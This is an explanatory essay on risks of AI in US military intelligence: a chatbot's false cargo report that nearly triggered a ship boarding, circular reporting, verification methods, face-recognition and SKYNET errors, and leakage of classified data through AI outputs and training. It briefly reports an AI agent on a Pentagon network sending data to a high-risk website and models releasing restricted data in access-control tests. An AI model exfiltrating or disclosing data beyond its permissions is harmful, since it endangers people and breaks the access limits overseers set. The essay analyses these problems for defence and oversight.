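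An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The familiar format apparently made the findings look like ordinary intelligence work. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (The Maritime Executive) adds that the analyst had not noticed the error.

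Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air. According to CNN's story, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials "dug deeper" into the report just before the operation was due to begin. They learned that the analyst had used AI and found that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The operation was stopped, and the ship continued its voyage.

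No public account explains why the officials checked. If they check before every boarding, they would probably catch the next false report too, but they might miss it if they checked this time only because one officer had doubts.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so the description of the report as "entirely false" comes from a single source. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), although a former senior official said the two are not necessarily very different. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the information about the cargo originated, did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately comment either, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

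The source who called the report false also said that it "almost started a war", which may overstate the danger. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found none, and the accusation led to a bitter diplomatic quarrel, not a war. But an armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been much riskier than an inspection in port. The 1993 case also shows that intelligence about a ship's cargo could be badly wrong long before chatbots existed.

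### How a false detail becomes intelligence

A language model can fill a gap in its material with a plausible invention, known as a hallucination, or misread a real document. Published accounts don't establish which happened with the Chinese ship. Comparing the model's answer with the manifest would expose an invented cargo, but might not help if the model had relied on an ambiguous intercept.

Suppose a ship's manifest lists "industrial pumps". An analyst asks a chatbot whether the cargo could serve a weapons programme, and it replies that some pumps of this kind can be used to enrich uranium. In a summary, the analyst writes "pumps suitable for enrichment". A second office, short of space, writes that the ship is carrying enrichment equipment, and cites the summary. A third office finds both reports and treats the second as confirmation of the first. Intelligence officers call this circular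 reporting, and it can happen even when each person makes only a small change.

Counting a repeated report as new evidence can make an officer far too confident. Suppose that 1 in 100 suspicious ships carries weapons parts, and that a report of such parts is 20 times as likely when they are on board as when they are not. The odds start at 1 to 99. One report raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of 17 per cent. A second, independent report would raise them to 400 to 99, or 80 per cent. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability is still 17 per cent, but an officer who treats them as independent will believe it is 80 per cent.

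US intelligence made mistakes of this kind before it had language models. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the Pentagon's DIA had circulated almost 100 reports from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose story of mobile germ-weapons laboratories was false. The DIA also concluded in 2002 that another source on the subject was a fabricator, but it did not recall his reporting, and Secretary of State Colin Powell drew on it in his 2003 speech to the United Nations.

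Language models make the common origin of two reports harder to see. Identical wording reveals when a person has copied a sentence, but a model paraphrases by default. A model that searches a database may also retrieve an original report and three summaries of it, and describe them as four reports. If the original proves false, the office that withdraws it can't find the summaries without provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from and what was done to it.

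The news coverage of the Chinese ship also shows how a report can be repeated without being confirmed. By the end of October, at least six other outlets had covered the incident and members of Congress had cited it in two letters. All of these accounts go back to CNN's investigation, so they amount to one source, although CNN spoke to four people.

Some details also changed when the Jerusalem Post retold CNN's story. *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, whereas CNN says officials discovered this and the analyst had used the AI. The newspaper also attributes the news about the aircraft to "the two other sources". In CNN's version, one of those two had also described the boarding party, so three people vouched for the preparations, not four. These are small errors in a story written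 within hours, and a language model summarising the Jerusalem Post would repeat them.

### The standards US analysts must meet

Two directives from the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, cover most of what went wrong here. Directive 206 requires analysts, in a finished assessment, to cite the source of the information their judgements depend on and describe its quality, including how old the information is, how the source could know it, and whether someone might be trying to deceive them.

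Directive 203 deals with reasoning. Analysts must separate what a source reported from what they themselves assume or conclude, consider other explanations, and state how uncertain they are. The directive gives fixed meanings to words of likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 20 to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45 to 55% |
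| Likely | 55 to 80% |
| Very likely | 80 to 95% |
| Almost certain | 95 to 99% |

Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. This rating is separate from the likelihood of the event. An analyst can have high confidence that a tossed coin has an even chance of landing heads, but low confidence in a judgement that a general is very likely to resign if it depends on one rumour. Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

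A chatbot can write "very likely" or "high confidence" without assessing likelihood or confidence, because those phrases are common in the reports it imitates. Whoever signs the report has to work out both ratings from the evidence.

CNN's sources described a patchwork of AI tools and safety procedures across the military and the intelligence agencies, with no single standard for verifying what AI generates. The Pentagon has also been short of people who could write one. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), citing Congress's audit office, reports that the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. But the older rules apply whether a person or an AI drafted the sentence. If the chatbot invented the mention of nuclear components, an analyst who had to cite the relevant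 line of the manifest would have found that it didn't exist.

In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons called for inspectors general to investigate both the ship report and the strike on the school in Minab, and to look for similar failures that the government has not disclosed. They wrote that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). No standard can guarantee that, just as none has kept out human errors. A more realistic requirement is that a second person can trace every claim that might lead to the use of force to its original source.

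### Checking a generated paragraph claim by claim

Suppose a chatbot drafts this invented paragraph about an invented ship:

> The freighter Orsa left Karsk on 3 March with 40 vacuum pumps of a type used in uranium enrichment. The buyer, Delta Trading, is a front for the national nuclear agency. Two intelligence reports confirm the cargo. The pumps will very likely reach an enrichment plant within a month.

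A checker splits the paragraph into separate claims and looks for the original evidence behind each one.

| Claim | What the checker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Orsa left Karsk on 3 March | The port log and the ship's tracking signal agree | Keep |
| It carries 40 vacuum pumps | The manifest lists "40 pumps, industrial" | Delete "vacuum" and cite the manifest |
| The pumps are of a type used in enrichment | No source; the chatbot inferred it from the word "vacuum", which it had added | Delete |
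| Delta Trading is a front for the nuclear agency | A 2019 newspaper article about a company with a similar name in another city | Delete unless company records link the two |
| Two reports confirm the cargo | The second report cites the first | Count one source |
| The pumps will very likely reach an enrichment plant | No evidence about their destination | Delete |

What is left is much less exciting:

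> The freighter Orsa left Karsk on 3 March. Its manifest lists 40 industrial pumps for Delta Trading. We have not confirmed the cargo or identified the type of pump, and we cannot judge whether the shipment is connected to a nuclear programme.

The second version, written after checking, replaces an alarming conclusion with a question. An officer who reads it has no reason to send aircraft, but has reason to ask the port for a packing list or the manufacturer for a model number.

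A checker does better to start with the claim that would change the decision if it were false. Here, that is the claim about the type of pump, which is the only reason for a boarding. The claim about the ship's departure is true and the easiest to verify, but a checker who starts by confirming the date, the port and the ship's name may come to trust the other claims too.

The checker also has to open each cited source, because models sometimes cite a real document that doesn't contain the claim. The checker then has to find out what the source's information is based on. A manifest records what the shipper declared, so it is good evidence of the declaration but weaker evidence of what is in the containers. A smuggler would also declare "industrial pumps", so the corrected paragraph doesn't describe the ship as innocent.

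A second chatbot can help check a paragraph written by the first by finding the source passage that supposedly supports each claim, provided that a person reads the passage. Asking it whether the paragraph is correct is much less useful, because it may repeat the first chatbot's mistake.

Checkers also need the analyst's question and the chatbot's full answer, since a leading question can produce a misleading reply. The National Archives has told US agencies to keep AI results as records when they rely on them for decisions or official business, though each agency decides when that applies (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Discarding either the question or the answer is hard to justify when the intelligence might lead to a boarding or a strike.

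At ten minutes a claim, checking the Orsa paragraph takes an hour, and checking a ten-page report with 100 claims takes two working days. A headquarters in a war doesn't have time to check everything its chatbots write, but it can check the few sentences on which an operation depends. In the case of the Chinese ship, there was evidently enough time to prepare aircraft and a boarding party.

### Face recognition

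Tools that identify people raise the same problem, but their output is a name or a phone number, which looks more like a fact than a paragraph does. A face-recognition system turns a photograph into numbers that describe the face, compares them with the numbers for every face in a stored gallery, and returns the closest matches. If the person in the photograph is not in the gallery, every name it returns is wrong.

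Large galleries contain more lookalikes. The expected number of false matches is roughly:

false matches = size of gallery × chance that two different people match

If the chance of a false match is one in a million for each face, a search of 1 million faces produces about one false match, and a search of 200 million produces about 200. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more suspects, especially in blurred or badly lit pictures. Error rates also differ between groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The best algorithms have improved since then.

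The same thing happened with fingerprints in a terrorism case. After bombs killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, the FBI searched its database for a print that Spanish police had found on a bag of detonators. The search produced 20 candidates, and an FBI examiner picked the fourth, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield. Two colleagues and a court-appointed expert agreed. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks, until Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print and begun to see its features in the blurred one from Madrid.

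Something similar can happen when a witness confirms a face match. In 2019 Michigan police ran a blurred picture of a watch thief through face-recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams among its candidates. The resulting document carried a warning, in capitals, that it was only an investigative lead. Detroit detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who chose him. She had seen the thief only in the video that the picture came from. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

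The contractor's choice depended on the software's match, so it was not a second, independent piece of evidence. The software had picked out someone who resembled the man in the video, so a person who compared Williams with the video was likely to see the resemblance too. Checking where Williams was on the day of the theft would have tested the match independently.

In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify, with which agents photograph people in the street and search government databases for their faces. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told the news site 404 Media that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an agent could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it.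 In January 2026, 404 Media reported that the app had returned two different names for one detained woman, both of them wrong. One case doesn't show how often the app fails, but when two scans of the same person return different names, at least one match must be false. Agents who must treat every match as definitive have no reason to scan a second time.

### Link analysis and SKYNET

Link analysis starts from a known suspect and maps the people connected to them through calls, payments, addresses or journeys. It can reveal that two apparently unrelated suspects share a landlord. The map also grows very quickly. If each person has 40 contacts and none overlap, one suspect leads to 40 people, then 1,600, then 64,000. Real networks overlap, which reduces the totals, but they also contain taxi firms and pharmacies that link thousands of strangers. Analysts usually remove these hubs, but they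 risk removing a shop that is used to pass messages.

A pattern-of-life model learns how known members of a group travel and use their phones, then searches for others who behave the same way. SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), combined this approach with analysis of contacts to look for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The programme is known from internal slides from about 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015. The model used features such as overnight trips, frequent changes of SIM card and phones that only received calls.

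The slides gave two false-alarm rates, both for a setting at which the model missed half of the couriers. One version had a rate of 0.18 per cent and an improved version 0.008 per cent. Christian Grothoff and Jens Porup, who analysed the slides for Ars Technica in 2016, reported that the NSA had examined the records of 55 million phones, out of about 120 million in use in Pakistan. Applied to those 55 million phones, the two rates give these numbers of wrong flags:

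- at 0.18 per cent, 55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000 phones
- at 0.008 per cent, 55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400 phones

Grothoff and Porup also gave a figure of 15,000 people for the lower rate, which they got by applying the rate to Pakistan's whole population of about 190 million. Many of those people had no phone in the data, so 4,400 is the better estimate for the phones the NSA examined. People share, lend and sell phones, so 4,400 phones may not correspond to 4,400 people.

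The rates are uncertain. According to Grothoff and Porup, the NSA used 100,000 randomly chosen phones and only seven known couriers, training the model on six couriers and testing whether it could find the seventh. A rate of 0.008 per cent therefore means eight false alarms. With so few, the true number of phones wrongly flagged among 55 million could plausibly be from about 1,900 to 8,700. The evidence on couriers is even weaker, since seven people already known to the NSA may have had little in common with those it had not found.

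The model gave one of its highest scores to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. A slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his job was to travel to places where militants lived and talk to people who knew them. The model may have measured his travel and contacts accurately, but it could not measure why he travelled, so a mediator or an aid worker could also get a high score.

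The published slides on the programme describe a search for couriers. They don't show that the NSA sent names from it to anyone planning strikes, or what other checks came afterwards, so they don't support Ars Technica's headline, which suggested that the programme might be killing thousands of innocent people.

### Why a lead is not a finding

SKYNET's figures can also support the case for such tools. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers. An analyst picking phones at random would find one courier in 55,000. At the lower false-alarm rate, the model would flag 500 couriers and 4,400 other people, so about one phone in ten on the list would belong to a courier. No team of analysts could have read 55 million phone records to produce that list.

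If one in ten people on a list is guilty, the list is very useful to an investigator deciding whose records to examine next. But being on it is a very poor reason to arrest or kill someone, because the other nine have done nothing.

The same applies to the chatbot and the manifest. Asking a model to search thousands of manifests for unusual cargo is sensible, and without AI perhaps nobody would have read that ship's papers. But the wrong answer went to commanders in the format of a finished report. If it had gone to a colleague as a question about one ship, it would have taken an hour of somebody's time.

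To turn a lead into a finding, an investigator needs evidence that does not depend on the tool. One practical test is whether the evidence would still point to this person or ship if the tool had named a different one. A shipping agent's invoice or a suspect's location on the day of the crime passes this test, but a line-up built around the tool's suggestion or a second report that cites the first does not. Evidence that passes can still be false, for instance if an enemy planted it.

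An agency that insists on independent evidence will sometimes let a real courier go, because a careful one may leave no trace except an odd pattern of calls. The agency can keep watching unconfirmed suspects, but this costs money and intrudes on the privacy of people who are mostly innocent. The expense and intrusion are also reasons to delete leads that come to nothing, as is the risk that another investigator can find an old flag in a database years later and mistake it for independent evidence.

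## Protecting outputs from exposure

Checking an output for errors also makes it more useful to an enemy who obtains it. How much the enemy gains, and for how long, depends on what leaks.

| What leaks | What an enemy can learn from it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | Which sites the other side has found and, from the gaps, which it has missed | Hours for a radar that can move, years for a bridge |
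| Ranking or confidence score | Which targets the other side values most, and which disguises are working | Until the other side changes its plan or its tool |
| Forecast | What the other side expects and, from the timing of changes, who may be informing it | Until the event, though an informant stays in danger afterwards |
| Analyst's queries | What the staff are considering | From before any decision until the operation |
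| Trained model | Parts of the material it learned from, and what it fails to recognise | Possibly years, because nobody can recall a copy |

Leaked scores can reveal more than a leaked target list. Suppose an army hides half its trucks under nets and half under cut branches, and the enemy's tool flags anything that scores above 0.6. If the trucks score about 0.55 under nets and 0.2 under branches, none of them is on the target list, and an army that sees only the list might conclude that both disguises work. If it also sees the scores, it learns that the nets barely work and can switch to branches before it loses a truck.

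The timing of a change in a forecast may be what makes its exposure dangerous. If a tool's estimate of the chance of a coup jumps from 10 to 60 per cent a few hours after the plotters meet, and no public news explains the jump, plotters who see the estimate can guess that someone at the meeting talked.

Queries can expose an intention before anyone has made a decision, and there are many of them. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for unclassified work, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). If each asked one question a week, the platform would accumulate about 88 million questions a year. The military versions of ChatGPT and Grok that it added in August are approved to handle "controlled unclassified information" (Cody, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*), which is too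 sensitive to publish but not secret.

### Harmless items that reveal a secret together

In an invented example, a country is planning a night raid in April on one of 20 harbours. Its AI tools produce three unclassified outputs, and the enemy obtains them all:

- A maintenance tool forecasts that a unit's eight long-range helicopters will all be fit to fly only from 12 to 18 April.
- A staffing tool puts interpreters on call for a dialect that people speak near just two of the harbours.
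- A weather assistant picks out 15 April as the only night that week with no moon and a high tide after midnight.

Each output has a plausible innocent explanation, such as an overhaul, an aid project or a safety notice for fishing boats. Suppose the enemy initially puts the chance of a raid that month at 1 per cent, and each output is five times as likely if a raid is coming as if it is not. If the innocent explanations are independent, seeing one output raises the enemy's estimate to about 5 per cent, two to 20 per cent and all three to 56 per cent.

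The enemy also learns where and when to look. With 20 harbours and 30 nights, it would have 600 combinations to guard. The helicopter forecast reduces them to 140, the interpreters to 14 and the weather report to 2, which a couple of patrol boats could cover.

US rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something that the separate items do not. But someone has to notice the combination first, and the items may come from mechanics, a language office and forecasters who never speak to one another. A language model with access to all three groups' outputs could connect them for anyone who asked.

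In 2018, analysts noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases, because soldiers had recorded their runs there. The Pentagon is still not well prepared for this kind of exposure. Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined ten Pentagon components and found that nine did not consistently train staff about the risks of publicly available digital information, and eight did not assess the threat in all the required areas.

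### The Army's memo on NGC2

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo that called for treating it as "very high risk".

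*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, quotes Chiulli on the Army's NGC2 prototype: "We cannot control who sees what." Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran other companies' software that the Army had not assessed. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought an enemy could plausibly get into the platform and stay there undetected. *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, by Pomerleau, also quotes Chiulli's complaint about a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

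Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that the company had already dealt with the problems during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the Army had addressed the issues immediately (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

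These replies are plausible for a prototype, and such reviews are meant to find flaws. None of the reports describes a leak. But Palantir's reply does not address the most serious complaint, because a platform with flawless code can still let a supply clerk read a target list. Anduril and Garciga offered no test results that outsiders could check.

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes how the Army was securing NGC2 by August 2026, when the system combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. An Army official said every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers used it, and the Army had excluded vendors that couldn't meet its security requirements. During a test, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone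 had compromised it.

Most of these measures address the complaint about unassessed software. The monitoring also improves on a system without logs, although monitoring what an application does is different from recording which files a user opens. The officials quoted did not say whether users could now open only the data they needed for their jobs, which was Chiulli's first concern.

The exercise also showed why soldiers resist security measures. An earlier version of the tablet software made them repeatedly type long passwords in moving vehicles while wearing combat gloves. Commanders then had the vendors redesign it to require only one log-in. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of poor connections, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

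More of the Army will soon depend on the same design. In June the Army chose Anduril's Lattice software as the common data layer for NGC2, with Palantir as its partner, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. A shared layer means fewer systems to secure, but a mistake in its access rules would affect every division that uses it. The Army has asked for $4 billion for NGC2 in the 2027 budget year, and its secretary argues in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than moving too fast. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in late 2025 Congress considered holding back half the programme's money until it had proof that NGC2 worked, but a system that works well in an exercise can still leak data.

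### Models that learn from classified data

When a language model reads a secret document to answer a question, the document leaves no trace in the model afterwards. But if developers train the model on the document, they change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Some of the document's content may then remain available to every later user, and nobody can delete the document from the weights as they would delete a file.

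Until this year, models on the Pentagon's classified networks could read classified data but were not trained on it, according to The Decoder. In March, MIT Technology Review (2026) reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the companies would train copies of their models, and the Pentagon would be the sole owner of the data. Company staff would need security clearances, and the Pentagon planned to test the idea on unclassified data first.

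*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the sequences in their training data. At those rates, a model trained on a million classified passages would memorise 1,000 to 100,000 of them. The range is wide partly because memorisation depends heavily on how often a sequence is repeated in the training data, and other measurements fall at both ends of it.

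At the high end, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two entire novels, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first Harry Potter, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model released in 2025. People quote both books constantly online. According to the paper, the result doesn't show that Claude memorises more than its competitors.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports little word-for-word recall. Given the first half of each of 965 documents from its training data, the model usually continued them in different words. One of the exceptions was a long Estonian medical text that appeared in the data several times. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI and privacy, argues that researchers have overstated the threat of word-for-word recall, especially for text that a model was trained on fewer than four times.

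That is only partly reassuring for an intelligence agency. Most classified reports are obscure, but the important ones are repeated in summaries, briefings and other reports, so a model would be most likely to memorise the reports that matter most. An enemy also doesn't need the exact words, since any wording that reveals that a source works in the transport ministry could get someone killed. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that a model can paraphrase restricted material without having memorised it.

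Counting the secrets a model repeats is not enough to measure leakage, because the model may have guessed some of them or copied them from the question. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that a model given text in a prompt reproduced passages from its training data no more often than similar passages that were not in that data.

An agency therefore needs a comparison group. It could train a model on 1,000 reports, hold back 1,000 similar ones, and ask it about the central fact in each. If the model gave the right answer for 80 of the reports it had seen and 30 of those it had not seen, training would account for about 50 disclosures, or 5 per cent of the reports.

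### Access rights in a shared model

An agency permits different people to read different documents. If developers train one model on all the documents, its users may learn something from those they aren't permitted to read. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose a strict rule that only people permitted to read every training document may use the model.

The rule makes a developer choose between more documents and more users. Suppose that an agency has 100 analysts and 10,000 reports, and that anyone who can read the more restricted reports can also read the others.

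| Reports used for training | Number of reports | Analysts who may use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Those open to all analysts | 6,000 | 100 |
| Also those on one region | 9,000 | 40 |
| Also those that identify informants | 10,000 | 10 |

Microsoft has a commercial interest in this rule because it uses a version of it in a product that trains models on a customer's own documents. But the logic is sound, since a user who is allowed to read everything that went into the model can't get a forbidden document out of it.

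The rule does not solve the problem of combined items, though. All 100 analysts are allowed to read the helicopter forecast, the interpreter list and the weather report, so all 100 could ask a model trained on these documents what the three have in common.

Weaker protections have their own limits. A filter on the model's answers can look for names or code words, but it can't tell whether a particular sentence came from a report that this user may not read. Differential privacy, a mathematical method that adds noise during training, limits how much any one document can affect the result. In its strictest form, removing one document can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where developers choose ε. For a group of k documents, the limit is:

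maximum change = e^(k × ε)

If ε is 0.1, one report can change a probability by a factor of at most about 1.1. But if 50 reports describe the same operation, the limit for the group is e^5, or about 148, which gives little protection. The developers could choose a much smaller ε, but Bhatt and colleagues think the extra noise would make the model too poor to deploy.

Most secret documents are better kept out of training. The model can instead use a database that supplies only the documents the user is allowed to see. If the user is drafting a message, the database should also leave out anything the recipient is not allowed to read. Looking up documents this way is slower than using a model trained on them and may give worse answers, but an administrator can withdraw a document or a user's access immediately.

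Ordinary database software should decide who can see which data, because language models don't enforce access rules reliably. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a test in which even GPT-4.1 struggled to apply several access rules at once, and in its own tests, models both released restricted data and refused permitted requests. Newer models probably do better, but a database applies a rule the same way every time. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes building the limits into the model, because crude filters and refusals make the model less useful. That could work as a second barrier behind the database.

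### Commercial suppliers

The companies that supply these models work closely with the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract is worth up to $200 million and is for prototypes to improve military decision-making, among other things. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced further deals that let Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others bring their AI onto classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*).

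The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed the risk of relying on a single model. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September that this reliance had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, and that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Using several suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them, but each brings more staff and software into contact with secrets. If the Pentagon starts training models on classified data, changing suppliers will also mean repeating the training and either destroying the old model or guarding it indefinitely.

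Contractors can expose data even when the model has no fault. *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture connected an AI agent to a secure Pentagon network and then sent data to a high-risk website.

### The bets on the Maduro raid

Secret information can also leak into public forecasts. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in a night raid. In April prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant who took part, with using classified information to bet on it. According to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid*, the indictment alleges that he opened an account in December on Polymarket, a prediction market, and placed 13 bets totaling a little over $33,000. His profit was $409,881, according to *Feds charge U.S. Army soldier who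 made $400,000 from Polymarket bets* (Roberts, 2026).

Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. His trial opened in New York on 8 December, and the jury has not yet reached a verdict. His lawyer told the jury that Van Dyke used no secret information and that nobody had ordered the raid when he placed the bets, according to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026). The prosecutor said Van Dyke broke an oath to protect classified information because he wanted to make money.

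Some of the charges also raise the technical question of whether Polymarket's contracts are "swaps", a financial product that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates. The court left that question for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). Fisher (2026) reports in *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet* that four days before the trial opened, the CFTC approved a rule against swaps on subjects that include war and assassination, though the wording Fisher quotes also refers to a public interest test.

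The person charged in this case allegedly knew a secret and bet on it, which he could have done without AI, using only a website.

The case matters here because many AI forecasting systems read market prices. When someone with secret knowledge buys a contract, the price tends to rise, which can partly reveal the secret. In this case, the price probably revealed little. A winning contract on Polymarket pays $1, and the alleged stakes and profit imply that Van Dyke paid an average of no more than about 8 cents for each dollar he got back. Prices that low still implied that the events were very unlikely. According to Roberts, the press reported on the unusual bets only after the raid.

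AI could make such traces easier to find. A government that fears a raid can't have staff watch thousands of markets all night, but software can check every price each morning. Suppose the price of a contract on a raid rises from 7 to 15 cents with no news to explain it. A forecasting tool that relies on prices would also raise its estimate, and its explanation might cite an unrelated newspaper story. Most such jumps will have nothing to do with secrets, so the government would get many false alarms, but checking them takes little effort. A country planning a raid should watch the same markets for these traces.

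Planners' own tools could also mislead them. An agency that knows about a planned raid might use a forecasting tool to check whether outsiders expect one, and find that the estimated chance has doubled. If the estimate rose because one of the agency's own people placed a bet that moved the market price, the apparently independent evidence would come from the agency's own secret.

### Defences and their costs

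The simplest defence is to let fewer people see an output. If each user has a probability p of leaking it in a year, whether by accident or on purpose, and users act independently, the chance of at least one leak among n users is:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000, an illustrative figure, the chance of a leak is 0.05 per cent with 5 users and 4.9 per cent with 500. With 100,000, roughly the number of people who use Maven, a leak is almost certain. Few of them need the whole target list. A fuel planner, for example, may need only the number of aircraft and how far they will fly.

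Organisations have to keep permissions up to date, but they often neglect this tedious work. In 2025 the Air Force found that incorrect permissions on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, might have exposed service members' personal and health information. A specialist quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Investigating Privacy Compromise on SharePoint Sites* said that many data owners fail to record who has access and why. The Air Force was going to block access to all its SharePoint sites, according to an internal email cited in SOFX's *Air Force Probes Possible SharePoint Data Exposure* (2025). Because its records were poor, it had to either risk exposing some people's data or disrupt everyone's work.

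Logging can reveal a leak early and discourage people who know that the system records what they open, though it does not stop a leak. The Van Dyke case began when Polymarket noticed suspicious activity and reported it. Security staff have to review the alerts, and if monitoring software on a platform with 1.7 million users wrongly flagged one user in a thousand each day, they would have 1,700 false alerts to examine. A log of queries is also one of the most revealing records an agency owns, so it needs stricter protection than most of the documents it refers to, even though investigators will need it after an error.

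Storing outputs separately makes them harder to combine. If the helicopter forecast and the interpreter list are on different systems with different users, a thief has to break into both. But analysts then can't compare them, and may miss a useful connection.

Limiting the detail in an output protects scores and forecasts. A tool could show "high" or "low" instead of 0.55, which would have hidden how badly the nets were working. But the people who use the output also lose that information. A forecast of "5 to 20 per cent" doesn't help the ambassador who would evacuate families at a 10 per cent risk of a coup. An officer who sees a flag without the evidence behind it can't check it properly. It is usually better to give full detail to the few people who make or review the decision, and a coarse version to everyone else.

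### When secrecy keeps out the people who need to know

Each of these defences can also keep information from someone who needs it. At Minab, an analyst noted that the site had changed, but the note stayed in a tool that was not linked to the target database. Even if secrecy was not the reason, the missing link withheld the information just as secrecy would have.

The Pentagon now officially regards excessive secrecy as a danger. In October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, to start within six months, of AI tools that decide how secret a piece of information is (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). In his memo, Feinberg complains of wrong classifications that trap "vital data in stovepipes". If the trial succeeds, the Air Force's system will become the single reference for all the Pentagon's original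 classification decisions. Until now, specially designated officials have made these decisions. They work with outdated software, and the Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper.

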